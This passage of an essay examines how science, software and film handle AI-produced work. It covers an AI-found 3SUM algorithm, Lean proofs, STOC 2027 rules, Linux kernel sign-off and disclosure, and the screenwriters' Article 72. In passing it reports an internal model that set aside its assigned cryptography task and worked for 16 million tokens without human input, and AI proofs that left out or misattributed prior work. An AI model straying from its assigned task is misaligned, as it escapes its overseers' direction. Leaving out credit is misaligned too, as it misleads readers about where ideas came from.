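By October 2026, Anthropic had published an AI proof in a different way, by giving it to two experts. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes two assumptions on which theoretical computer scientists had built many other results. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps, and researchers assumed that no method could do substantially better. The new one takes about $n^{1.9992}$. The other assumption was that finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of $n$ points takes about $n^3$ steps, and the new method takes about $n^{2.9995}$. These savings are tiny, but the assumptions ruled out any reduction in the exponent.

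The first page states that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm, and that the two authors "take full responsibility for this paper." According to a section at the end, an Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead developed the algorithm, in a session that produced 16 million tokens (the word fragments models write in) with no human input. In September, Anthropic shared the algorithm with Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation.

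A week after the paper appeared, Vassilevska Williams described the work she and Alman had done on the model's proof. The proof had invented parts that it could have cited, omitted many citations and used unnecessary algebra, and only an expert could read it. It also gave only a randomized algorithm, one that makes random choices. She and Alman fixed all of this and extended the method to a potentially harder problem.

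Alman and Vassilevska Williams therefore do well on the four questions. Readers know who they are, and both are experts on the methods the proof uses. They rewrote the proof, so they can explain and correct it, and their reputations would suffer if it were wrong. De Prony could vouch for his logarithm tables because he had designed the calculation. Alman and Vassilevska Williams did not design the proof, but by the end they understood it about as well as if they had.

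Alman and Vassilevska Williams did the work in their individual capacities, outside their university duties. Journals usually ask an author's institution to investigate a complaint, but it isn't clear that either university would consider itself responsible for investigating this paper.

Credit was more contentious, and some colleagues were sad or angry that Anthropic had approached these two people and not others. Vassilevska Williams believes people in her field were very close to the result. She and a doctoral student, Shyan Akmal, had tried the same approach with other ingredients, and he had left his notes on it untouched since March 2023. She gave the notes to two public Claude models, along with a 1982 paper on matrix multiplication and a paper stating related conjectures. Both models refuted the conjectures in under half an hour, and with a second prompt, each found the key algorithm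 within about 45 minutes. Without the notes, neither model succeeded in three attempts.

This shows that the notes contained a valuable idea. It is weaker evidence that she and Akmal were an hour from the result, because she chose the 1982 paper after seeing the answer, and finding that paper in the literature was part of the remaining work. It also does not show that the internal model drew on the notes. She concludes more broadly that credit for such a discovery now belongs to the whole field, since the models use everyone's ideas at once without a record of where they came from. She writes that readers can see only whether the authors brought new understanding.

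### What a machine-checked proof settles

Many AI proofs now come with a version in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that software can check it. A person or a model writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument. A small program verifies that each step follows from the previous ones by the rules of logic. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem as written is true, whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

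With a Lean proof, a signer has less to check herself. Fortnow's outsider could publish a correct theorem with a Lean proof without understanding any of its steps, and readers would not have to trust her about them. The geriatrician has no comparable check, because no software can detect that a date in a hospital database is the wrong one.

Lean can verify a theorem but cannot check whether it is the one the paper states. If someone accidentally defines the prime numbers to include 1, Lean will verify theorems about that set of numbers, and some of them will be false for the primes. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, attributes the difficulty to translating between the computer's version of a concept and the human one.

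In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and both had Lean proofs. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), a report on the small news site Novaknown, states that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. According to Anthropic's paper, AI models compared its Lean proof with the printed one.

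If the formal theorem is weaker than the announced one, the announced one may still be true, but readers depend on the ordinary written proof, and on whoever has read it, for the part the formal theorem doesn't cover. Comparing the two theorems takes much less work than checking the proof, since it involves only the statements and the definitions behind them. A human signature on that comparison would be valuable because the signer could realistically do the checking she vouched for. Novaknown reports that three academics whom OpenAI recruited are running a review without pay or a confidentiality agreement.

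After Alman and Vassilevska Williams had finished writing the 3SUM paper, an Anthropic model checked its main results in Lean. The checked results include the algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths, which grew out of the machine's discovery. They do not include the extension that Alman and Vassilevska Williams derived themselves, or the refutations of conjectures that rely on it, so the two of them alone vouch for those parts.

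Someone also has to explain the result. Anthropic posted *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) on Hexagon, an online archive, with itself as the only contributor. The paper is labeled there "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". Readers could not have learned this from a byline, and few human authors would admit it. The labels would be more useful if they named who understands which parts.

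### Who had the idea first

Lean does not check whether an idea is new. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from a later model, each with a Lean proof. Within days, mathematicians complained that two of the results used recent work without proper credit. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University argues that the company effectively plagiarized him. The result on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space relies on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016, and the paper presented that argument as its own.

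The other complaint was about group theory, the study of a basic kind of algebraic structure. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge told the magazine that the key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI had announced that nobody had made progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade, and it later corrected the announcement. A spokesperson said that OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results, met the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

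Readers least needed OpenAI to vouch for the proof's correctness, because Lean had already checked it. Miller complained about attribution, which only people who know the literature can settle. The Leiden Declaration holds human authors responsible for complete and accurate citations as well as for correct proofs. It recommends that they search for the sources behind an AI result and state in the paper when they cannot give satisfactory credit. Alman and Vassilevska Williams did this kind of work when they added the citations that Claude had left out.

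OpenAI and the declaration's signatories also disagree about who deserves credit for the proof itself. The declaration reserves credit and responsibility for humans. OpenAI replied that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof was produced. One of the people behind the declaration told Harris that it was clever and "extremely political" of the company to take all the responsibility and none of the credit.

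OpenAI's position is more accurate about who found the proofs. It also benefits the company, which sells the system that gets the credit. Gasarch imagines an AI company that hires three people to solve a problem and then claims that its AI solved it, to attract attention and investment. He also imagines three mathematicians who hide an AI's work because they think this will help them win grants. A reader who only wants the theorem may not care about either lie, but an investor or a funding agency would. Both cases are hypothetical, and OpenAI published accounts of its model's reasoning, which make such deception harder.

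People also still dispute credit with one another. After OpenAI announced in September that its agents had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, publicly asked whether the company had taken up a research direction it learned of from him and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster also accused an OpenAI researcher of pushing to remove Alpöge from the authorship because he worked for a competitor. If the accusation is true, Alpöge nearly lost his place in the byline because of a corporate rivalry, and the remedy would be the traditional one, an objection from a co-author.

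### STOC 2027

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), sponsored by ACM's theory group, is one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science. The program committee for its 2027 meeting, the 99 researchers who select the papers, rewrote the rules because of AI. The main reason, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, is that people can now use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. They would then give talks and be unable to answer basic questions.

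The committee also feared a sharp rise in submissions. The two previous meetings had each received about 800, but two other theory conferences had just seen increases of 50% and 66%. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more if it did nothing.

The STOC call for papers sets these conditions:

- All listed authors must be human and are responsible for the submission.
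- Nobody may appear on more than five submissions.
- Submissions carry their authors' names, and the organizers post them publicly.
- Authors must post the same version to arXiv before the deadline.
- Authors must disclose substantive use of AI, though not light editing of their own text.
- Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work.

The limit of five counts every paper that lists the author, so a team cannot get around it by taking turns to submit, as it can with arXiv's cap of two papers a month. Naming authors also reverses the practice at the NeurIPS position paper track, where reviewers could not know whose work they were reading. The committee argued that authors should be willing to stand behind their work. However, reviewers may favor well-known names, which is a greater risk for an unknown author with an excellent AI-assisted proof than for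 a professor.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one listed author to appear in the video and give the talk, which should reflect the authors' own understanding. AI may help with the slides but may not present. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering its technical merits.

The video requirement makes it harder to submit a proof that none of its authors can follow, but it is a weaker test than the live interviews that Nihar Shah held with authors at a machine learning journal. Nobody can ask questions during a recording, and an author can rehearse a script that a chatbot wrote. The author would still have to learn a good deal to deliver it well, which is partly what the committee wants. Only one author has to appear, so the video gives little evidence that the others understand the proof. The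 rule may also hurt people who understand their proofs but speak badly, although authors can ask the chair for an exception.

Reviewers don't have to watch the videos either. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, about twice the usual number and more than the committee had forecast. At 20 to 30 minutes each, the videos would total roughly 555 to 830 hours, or six to eight hours per committee member if every video had one viewer. That is a lot of work but feasible. The organizers will not publish the videos.

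Submissions evidently rose despite the limits, though they might have risen more without them. The committee called the rules experiments and will not announce its decisions until February 2027.

### Separate tracks

Uriel Feige, a theoretical computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, proposes sorting papers into four classes by how much AI contributed (*A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, 2026). A conference could combine some of the classes, and each track would accept its own best papers.

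| Class | Contribution of AI | What the authors declare |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | They used no AI tools |
| AI acknowledged | Too small to make a person an author | Each author contributed more than all the AI tools together |
| AI as a coauthor | Enough to make a person an author | All the human authors contributed significantly, with the help of named tools |
| AI as the main contributor | Enough to make a person the leading author | Which tools they used, and that they understand the paper well enough to present it and answer questions |

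Alman and Vassilevska Williams would belong in the last class, and so would Fortnow's outsider if she had learned her proof. Under Feige's scheme, these authors must understand the proof, whereas a medical journal would require them to have contributed to the work. The scheme could also require understanding from the third class, since someone can contribute significantly to half a paper and be unable to explain the half that came from AI.

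The second class depends on authors judging their own share, which is hard to do honestly. Vassilevska Williams warns that people who use a language model cannot fully trust their own sense of what they contributed, because the model may have given them other researchers' ideas. If the first two classes came to carry more prestige, authors would also have a reason to understate what AI did, as authors in medical journals appear to do. Feige wants submissions to carry names so that authors are accountable for their declarations.

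Committees that hire researchers could test understanding more thoroughly than STOC can with 1,665 submissions. They interview only a few candidates and can ask each one to prove the main lemma of her own paper at a whiteboard.

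## The Linux kernel: only a human may sign off code

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most servers and every Android phone. Each change to its code has its own list of names, with labels that show what each person did, whereas a scientific paper usually has one list for everyone who worked on it.

Developers propose a change, called a patch, by emailing it to the people who maintain that part of the kernel. Maintainers who accept it pass it on until it reaches Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say. The patch then becomes a commit, and its message joins the project's permanent history.

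### One patch, line by line

In the invented example below, two developers fix a bug with the help of an AI tool. The labels follow *Submitting patches* in the Linux kernel documentation and the project's AI rule as of September 2026.

```
From: Anna Weber <anna@example.org>
Subject: usb: hub: give slow docking stations time to reset

Some docking stations need two seconds to reset. The kernel gives
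up after one, and the keyboard stays dead until the user replugs it.
Wait three seconds instead.

Fixes: 3c9e51b07a2d ("usb: hub: shorten reset delay")
Assisted-by: LLM
Co-developed-by: Joe Murray <joe@example.org>
Signed-off-by: Joe Murray <joe@example.org>
Signed-off-by: Anna Weber <anna@example.org>
Tested-by: Omar Said <omar@example.org>
Reviewed-by: Sofie Berg <sofie@example.org>
Signed-off-by: Kate Byrne <kate@example.org>
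```

- `From` names Weber as the author, who gets the credit in the permanent record.
- `Subject` gives the part of the kernel and the change. The paragraph below it explains the problem to someone who may read it years later.
- `Fixes` identifies the earlier commit that caused the bug.
- `Assisted-by` shows that the developers used a large language model (LLM).
- `Co-developed-by` credits Murray as a second author. His own sign-off has to follow immediately.
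- `Signed-off-by`, on Weber's line, certifies that she has the right to contribute the code.
- `Tested-by` means that Said ran the patch successfully on at least one machine.
- `Reviewed-by` means that Berg examined the patch, thinks it worth having and knows of no problem that should keep it out.
- The last `Signed-off-by` belongs to Byrne, the maintainer who accepted the patch and passed it on.

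Credit and sign-off are therefore separate, since Said and Berg are credited but do not sign off. Byrne signs off without claiming to have written anything. This resembles Rennie's division between contributors and guarantors, except that none of these five people guarantees that the patch works. The statement Berg accepts as a reviewer expressly rules out any warranty.

### What the sign-off certifies

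By signing off, Weber agrees to the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a short text about the legal status of the code. She certifies that at least one of these is true:

1. She created the contribution, or part of it, and has the right to submit it under its open-source license.
2. It builds on earlier work that, as far as she knows, has a suitable license allowing her to submit it.
3. Someone who made the same certification gave it to her directly, and she has not changed it.

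The person who signs off also accepts that the record of her contribution, including her name, is public and permanent. She must use a known identity so that readers can tell who she is.

The certificate doesn't cover whether the code works or whether she understands it. Git, the program developers use to record changes, adds the sign-off if she types `-s` with the commit command, so she may well sign every patch out of habit.

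The certificate fits AI-written code awkwardly. Suppose Weber described the bug to an AI system and submitted whatever it returned. She could not use the third option, because no person certified the code before she got it. The first would apply only if describing the bug counts as creating part of the fix, a question much like the one the geriatrician faced over her one-line study idea. She cannot see which programs the model learned from or whether it copied one of them, but she could still honestly sign under the second option, because it is qualified by the words "to the best of my knowledge."

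### The rule on AI

Kernel developer Sasha Levin posted a written rule on AI in December 2025, and it took effect with Linux 7.0 in 2026. The current version, in *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation, forbids AI agents from adding a sign-off, on the grounds that only humans can legally certify the origin of code. The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the license, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution.

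The duties to review the code and take full responsibility for it go well beyond what the certificate requires. But Weber's sign-off would look the same whether she had studied every line or none.

Part of the rule is for AI assistants. Levin's patch added a notice to the kernel's README file telling them to read the rule before contributing. An assistant that finds a bug must try to reproduce it, write and test a fix, and state anything it could not test. It must leave the result to a person and never send anything itself. Even if the assistant follows these instructions, its user can still sign off the fix with `-s` without reading it.

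Until October 2026 the rule also required the `Assisted-by` line. Maintainers argued about that line more than about anything else.

### The argument over a label

In June 2025 Levin gave a conference talk about a kernel patch he had generated with an LLM. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, this surprised some of his colleagues, including the maintainer who had accepted the patch through the usual process without knowing how Levin had made it.

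David Alan Gilbert then proposed a tag for disclosing AI tools. One developer replied that he saw no benefit in a standard label and that people should explain in ordinary prose how they made a patch. In July 2025, developers discussing a proposal by Levin considered a stricter "traffic light" system. Each part of the kernel would accept patches from any source, ask newcomers using AI tools to get a trusted developer's review first, or refuse tool-generated patches that lacked prior approval. One developer wanted refusal to be the default. Levin objected that the project already allowed tool-assisted patches and that nobody should set policy for other maintainers. Steven Rostedt wanted a written policy that maintainers who did not want to deal with AI code could point to.

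The maintainers reached a compromise at their 2025 summit, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). A human would be accountable for every patch, purely machine-generated submissions would be unwelcome, and developers would disclose the tools they used. Levin promised to write these terms down but did not commit to enforcing them.

The tag originally had to include the model's name and version. In July 2026 Christian Brauner proposed replacing them with "LLM", arguing that the names were free advertising for software companies and added little useful information. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, was nervous about applying the change without a consensus, and noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding what the model had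 done, such as design, code or tests.

Another developer's sample tags, which appear in an email from Laurent Pinchart, range from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". The last tag would help a reviewer most, but contributors are least likely to use it.

Some maintainers wanted no label at all. Jeff Layton complained that the tags conveyed little useful information, and Brauner would have let each part of the kernel decide whether to require them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, defended the tag because he reviews a patch differently when he knows that an LLM was involved. He wrote that he could ask if he suspected someone of hiding it, and if they lied, "that's on them." When enforcement came up in another thread, a developer replied that people can simply deny using an LLM, and suspected that this had already happened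 in the kernel's memory-management code.

### Dropping the label

The skeptics won in October 2026. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports the figures behind Levin's proposal to remove the tag. About 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3, up to its seventh test version, carried the tag, but developers believe AI use is much more common. Many contributors did not know about the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal, and by November the requirement was gone from the documentation.

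Ten percent is still a higher disclosure rate than most medical journals achieve, and kernel developers had a similar reason not to disclose. One person who replied to Corbet on a social network pointed out that people will be less open about using an LLM if a tag makes reviewers less welcoming.

Pinchart opposed the removal, arguing that a project should state what it expects even if some people will cheat. Torvalds answered that he didn't understand the "idiotic concept" of forbidding AI for particular purposes. He wrote that developers should understand what they are doing, and that the tools they use show little about whether they do. He sarcastically suggested that the project might as well ban compilers and make everyone write machine instructions by hand. According to OpenNET, a Russian news site, he also joked about banning text editors, since a competent developer should be able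 to write a commit message without correcting it.

Torvalds is right that a tag does not measure understanding, but his comparison of AI to a compiler is weaker on responsibility. Programmers seldom read a compiler's output, because compilers follow fixed rules and millions of people depend on the same few compilers. The kernel's rule requires the submitter to review everything an AI system generates, so the project does not treat AI as one more compiler.

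Maintainers agreed that contributors should use the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, to explain how they made the patches, according to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's critical blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026). Reviewers will see the cover letter, but it does not become part of the code's permanent history. LPAR objects that this will make it hard to tell whether AI code caused a serious defect.

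The tag was never good enough for comparing AI-assisted commits with human ones. A missing tag did not show that a human wrote the code, so the comparison would have counted a lot of AI code as human. The original tag included the model's name, so if a model turned out to make a particular kind of mistake, a maintainer could have searched for patches tagged with its name. Maintainers had already lost that option in the summer, when the tag became "LLM".

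LPAR's other objection is legal. The kernel's license, the GPL, relies on copyright to require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. The US Copyright Office protects only the human contributions to a partly AI-generated work and expects applicants to identify the rest. LPAR argues that nobody can enforce the license if nobody can tell which parts people wrote. This goes too far, since most of the kernel is older than AI coding tools, and a company that distributed a modified version without its source would still be copying code that people wrote. The argument is stronger for a new component written almost entirely by AI.

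### Projects that refuse AI code

The GCC project, which makes a compiler widely used to build Linux, has banned significant AI-generated changes, according to a headline on OpenNET. Reviewers no longer have to read such changes from contributors who obey the ban. The ban also gives maintainers a reason to refuse a patch without arguing about its quality, as Rostedt wanted. But contributors can deny using AI, just as kernel contributors can, and GCC's maintainers also have to decide which changes are significant.

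In August 2026 Kroah-Hartman announced a narrower ban within the kernel, saying he would no longer accept LLM-generated or LLM-assisted patches in the staging area. This area holds drivers that do not yet meet the kernel's standard, and many newcomers start there. He makes an exception for security fixes if the contributor has tested them on the hardware that the driver controls.

This exception requires testing on the device, which is more useful than a declaration about tools. A person who has plugged in the device and watched the bug disappear knows at least that the patch works there. The ban also keeps the staging area useful for learning. The person who warned Corbet that a cool reception would make people less open had also seen trivial patches with the tag, and wondered why the contributors hadn't done the work themselves and learned from it.

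### More patches to review

AI makes patches and bug reports easy to produce, but someone still has to examine them. The kernel's AI rule includes a complaint that maintainers "currently waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". For that reason, it requires an assistant to say when it could not reproduce a bug or test a fix.

The volume of kernel changes has grown. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) cites a count of 19,671 commits in the merge window, the opening phase of a release, when maintainers bring in new work. That is more than Linux 7.3 had gathered by its seventh test version, although the two counts may not include the same kinds of commit. A week later, in *Linux 7.4-rc2*, Torvalds (2026) wrote that AI fixes had driven much of the latest batch and that he would stop mentioning this because everyone could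 take it for granted. The changes that touched the most files came from Coccinelle, an older tool that applies scripted edits without AI.

He also passed on a maintainer's report that in BPF, fixes were arriving faster than new bug reports. BPF is the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point. If they do, part of the extra work may turn out to be a backlog of old bugs that AI tools have uncovered.

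None of these numbers measures how long reviewers spend on each patch. In September, Torvalds joked that AI was an easy thing to blame for an unusually large test version. Constantin (2026) noted in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that the tag could have helped settle the matter and that nobody had checked. A count of tags would have given only a minimum figure for AI use.

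Kernel developers also review code with AI systems, including one from Meta, as Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. These systems may catch errors that tired humans miss. But Weber could then submit a patch she did not write to a maintainer who relies mainly on automated review, and Byrne's sign-off would certify only that the patch had a proper legal origin.

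### Whoever maintains it next

Kernel review does test contributors' understanding to some extent. Each patch should contain a single change that reviewers can easily verify, and contributors have to answer reviewers' comments or risk being ignored. Berg might ask Weber why she chose three seconds. If Weber can explain that the slowest docking station she tested took 2.4 seconds, she shows that she can answer for the patch, which her sign-off alone would not show. But she could also paste the question into a chatbot and send back the reply, as the student did in Fortnow's puzzle.

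The answer matters more for code than for most papers, because other people have to keep the code working. Suppose that in 2031 the three-second wait makes a new kind of medical monitor start too slowly. A developer looks up the commit, finds Weber's name and writes to her. She may remember the test if she wrote the patch, but if an AI system wrote it and she only signed, she knows no more than what is in the commit message, which the same system may have written. If she has left the project, the developer has to ask Byrne or whoever has Byrne's job by then. That person has to maintain the delay without knowing whether the three seconds were measured or guessed, and has to find the old docking stations and retest them before changing it.

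The kernel is more likely than most projects to keep its contributors because, as another reply to Corbet pointed out, it can offer them life-changing opportunities that most open-source projects cannot. But its prestige also attracts people who don't intend to stay. Someone answering Kroah-Hartman's announcement suspected that many of them had read that having an AI system improve the kernel would look good on a résumé.

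## Screenwriters: the human gets the credit by contract

Signing off a patch earns a kernel developer no money, but a screen credit can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. American screenwriters therefore worried more about who would be paid for a script written by AI than about who would be responsible for it.

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), a union with western and eastern branches, represents about 11,500 film and television writers. According to Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI*, it negotiates minimum pay with all the major studios as a group. Its members went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The law firm McGuireWoods lists their three demands about AI: that it not write or rewrite "literary material", that studios not use its output as source material, and that nobody train it on work written under the guild's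 contract.

In the contract, "literary material" means writing that earns guild pay and credit. WGA East's *Screen Credits Manual* applies the term to stories, outlines, dialogue and complete screenplays, among other things.

### How the guild decides who wrote a film

Studios often hire several writers in turn to work on the same script. After the main filming ends, the company sends the guild and the writers a notice proposing the credits. According to WGA East's *Theatrical Credits Procedures Guide*, the notice must name everyone who took part in the writing, including people the company does not want to credit.

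Any of those writers can object, and so can the guild. Under the agreement that ended the strike (WGA, 2023), the company then hands over the script, everything the participating writers wrote for it, and any source material, such as a novel. A committee of guild members compares the drafts and normally decides within 21 business days, and it can investigate and hold hearings first. Its decision binds both the company and the writers.

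To share a screenplay credit, a writer normally has to have contributed more than a third of the script. Arbiters judge the contribution by dramatic structure, scenes, characters and dialogue, not by counting lines, and a WGA table of credit rules lets a writer reach the threshold through any or all of these. Anyone who rewrites an original screenplay, meaning one that the first writer did not adapt from somebody else's story, has to contribute half.

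Medical editors leave researchers to settle their own bylines and seldom see an early draft. The guild's arbiters, by contrast, have a good record of where a script came from and no stake in the result. But the drafts show only which writer delivered which pages, not how she produced them. That hardly mattered when a writer had to write a page herself or pay someone else to.

### What a credit is worth

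A writer keeps the fee for her draft whether or not she gets a credit, but a credit brings further payments. Under WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026), the credited writers of a feature film receive 1.2% of what the distributor earns from television, streaming and online rental, a payment known as a residual. If the distributor earns $20 million this way, the writers share $240,000. They also share $12,500 for the studio's right to publish the script. Films and series made for the big streaming services pay residuals by a different formula, with a bonus for the credited writers if enough people watch.

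Credit for the story also brings separated rights, which the author of an original story keeps even though the studio owns the script. They include payments for sequels and, within limits, the right to publish a book based on the script.

A writer who contributed 30% of the script may get none of this. Every page that counts as somebody else's work makes it harder for her to qualify. Before 2023, nobody had settled whether AI-generated pages could count this way.

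### Article 72, clause by clause

The 2023 agreement added Article 72, which has seven paragraphs:

- A defines generative AI, giving ChatGPT as an example, and distinguishes it from the older tools that make visual effects.
- B states that neither kind of AI is a person, so neither is a writer, and what it writes is not literary material.
- C covers unpublished AI text that a company gives to a writer as the basis for her work. The company has to tell her where the text came from and cannot use it to reduce her pay, her credit or her separated rights.
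- D requires a writer to get the company's consent before using AI and to follow its policies. The company can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright.
- E forbids companies to make writing with AI a condition of employment. They can still require her to use software that checks a script for plagiarism.
- F leaves open whether companies can train AI on writers' work. Each side keeps whatever legal rights it has.
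- G obliges each company to meet the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss how it uses AI.

Paragraph B rests on the same premise as the medical editors' rule, that a machine cannot be an author. The editors infer that a human must answer for the text, whereas the guild and the studios agreed that the text has no standing under the contract as anybody's work. The strikers did not get a ban on machine writing, so studios can still generate screenplays.

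Paragraph C applies this to two more of the contract's terms. Assigned material is what a company gives a writer to work from, and it can lower her minimum fee. Source material is what a screenplay is based on, and it can limit her credit. A writer who adapts a novel cannot receive a story credit, because the novelist thought of the story. AI text counts as neither. One writer quoted in LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* said that it "does not stand on its own", so nobody can treat it like a book to adapt.

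Because C covers only unpublished text, a studio could have tried to get around it by generating a novel, selling it for a week and then hiring someone to adapt it. The companies promised not to publish AI text for that purpose, but the promise does not cover outsiders. If someone unconnected with the studio generates a novel that sells well, the book would apparently count as source material like any other, and its adapter would lose the story credit.

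The guild describes the duty to disclose more broadly than the contract does. WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, says employers must disclose any AI-generated material they give writers, even AI-generated notes on a script. Paragraph C requires disclosure only when the company instructs the writer to base her work on the material. A studio that passes on a chatbot's comments as an executive's own could argue that it has not breached the contract.

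### An AI screenplay at 2026 rates

The first of the contract's two examples for paragraph C shows how much money is involved. Suppose a studio has an AI system write a complete screenplay about a lighthouse keeper who finds a sunken submarine, then gives it to a screenwriter, Nora Quinn, and tells her to rewrite it. The table shows the least she could earn between May 2026 and May 2027 under three ways of treating the AI-written script. Films that cost $5 million or more count as high budget.

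| Treatment of the AI script | High budget | Low budget | Effect on Quinn's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As another writer's screenplay, which she rewrites | $46,152 | $30,273 | The machine's draft counts against her share |
| As source material, like a novel, which she adapts | $103,822 | $50,448 | No story credit |
| As nothing, which Article 72 requires | $126,899 | $61,990 | She counts as the first writer and can receive full credit |

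The example in the contract adds two minimums, one for a screenplay and one for working without assigned material. In the 2026 schedule, these appear to be $103,822 and $23,077 for a high-budget film. Their sum equals the schedule's price for an original screenplay.

The studio therefore pays about two and three-quarter times what a rewrite would cost, the same as if there were no AI script. Even a "page-one rewrite", a new category in which a writer is expressly hired under the contract to start the script over, has a minimum of $57,500. Quinn would probably get a second payment, because a studio that hires someone near the minimum to write a first draft must also pay her for a rewrite.

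In the second example, the AI system produces only a story, and the company asks a writer to turn it into a television script. She gets the fee for both story and script, which is $47,460 for an hour of network prime time, compared with $31,225 for the script alone.

These are minimum rates, and a well-known writer negotiates a much higher fee. The contract does not stop a studio from offering her less than usual because a draft already exists, or from using AI to decide which ideas are worth hiring a writer for. But it removes the simplest way to save money, which was to generate a script and pay a human the lower rate to fix it.

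The studio then pays Ben Hale $46,152 to rewrite Quinn's version. Even if Quinn had changed only a fifth of the AI system's text, the arbiters would still have to consider the screenplay she delivered, and they have no instruction in the contract to subtract the AI system's pages. Since the screenplay is original, Hale has to contribute half of the final version to share the credit, and any of the AI system's text that remains counts as Quinn's work.

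### When AI text becomes the writer's own

Under the final rule in Paragraph C, if a writer chooses to use AI with the company's consent, or to incorporate AI material in her script, the result "shall be considered literary material and not material 'produced' by" AI.

Authorship of the same scene can therefore depend on who types the prompt. If a studio executive types it and sends Quinn the scene, the scene has no author. If Quinn types it with the studio's permission, the scene counts as her work. She receives full pay and credit, and arbiters treat the scene like any page she wrote by hand. The contract sets no minimum for how much she must add.

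This removes the credit side of the credit–blame asymmetry, at least for pay and screen credit.

A union had good reason to want this rule. Without it, a studio could have used paragraph B against its own writers. If Quinn used a chatbot to fix a weak scene, the studio might have claimed that part of her script was machine-made and therefore not literary material, and that she should get a smaller fee or a smaller share of the credit. To protect her income, she would have had to prove which sentences were hers, as NeurIPS position-paper authors did.

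The contract allows more use of AI than some writers expected. A writer with permission can have a chatbot draft every scene. One writer told LAist that every writer he knew loathed AI, and he imagined that using it might someday qualify as research.

Paragraph E bars the studio from ordering her to do so. It protects her less if the studio sets a deadline that only someone using AI could meet, or quietly prefers writers who ask for consent.

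### AI text without consent

On her next job, Quinn pastes her outline into a chatbot without asking, changes some names and delivers the draft as her own.

Article 72 sets no penalty for this. The company has the right to reject her use of AI, and she has broken its policies, so it may have a claim against her under her contract. It is harder to say whether she keeps her credit. The sentence that makes AI text the writer's own applies only if the company consented, so paragraph B seems to govern the draft. Under a strict reading, the AI-generated pages are not literary material. The studio could argue that it owes her no minimum fee for them, and Hale, hired to rewrite the script, could argue in arbitration that he is its first writer.

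Quinn could reply that AI did not "produce" the script because she wrote the outline, chose among the chatbot's versions and edited the result. The contract doesn't specify how much editing is enough to support that argument. When the company has consented, no such test is needed because everything counts as hers.

Somebody would first have to find out that she used a chatbot. The arbiters receive her drafts, but a chatbot's draft looks like any other. They can investigate, and Hale has a financial reason to complain, which readers of a medical journal seldom have. But he would need evidence, and he probably sees only the script. The studio could demand her chat logs, but it may not want to, because they could show that nobody can own the copyright in half its film.

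Honest writers benefit from asking the studio for consent to use AI, because consent removes any doubt that the pages are theirs. They lack this incentive only when they expect the studio to refuse.

The guild also depends on its members to report what studios do. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of advice updated in November 2026, asks anyone who receives AI material or a request to use AI to contact the guild. It tells writers to refuse if a studio wants to use AI to transcribe a pitch meeting, since a transcript would give the studio a written version of ideas it has not paid for. The guild actions it lists are court briefs, letters to studios and submissions to lawmakers. None is a dispute over AI text in a particular script, which may mean that Article 72 is working or that violations are going unnoticed.

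### What the 2026 contract changed

The current contract runs from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030. It keeps the 2023 terms except where the new agreement amends them, and the text published by the WGA (2026) amends only paragraph G of Article 72. The contract adds no new rule on AI and credit, and its provisions on pay, disclosure and consent are unchanged from 2023.

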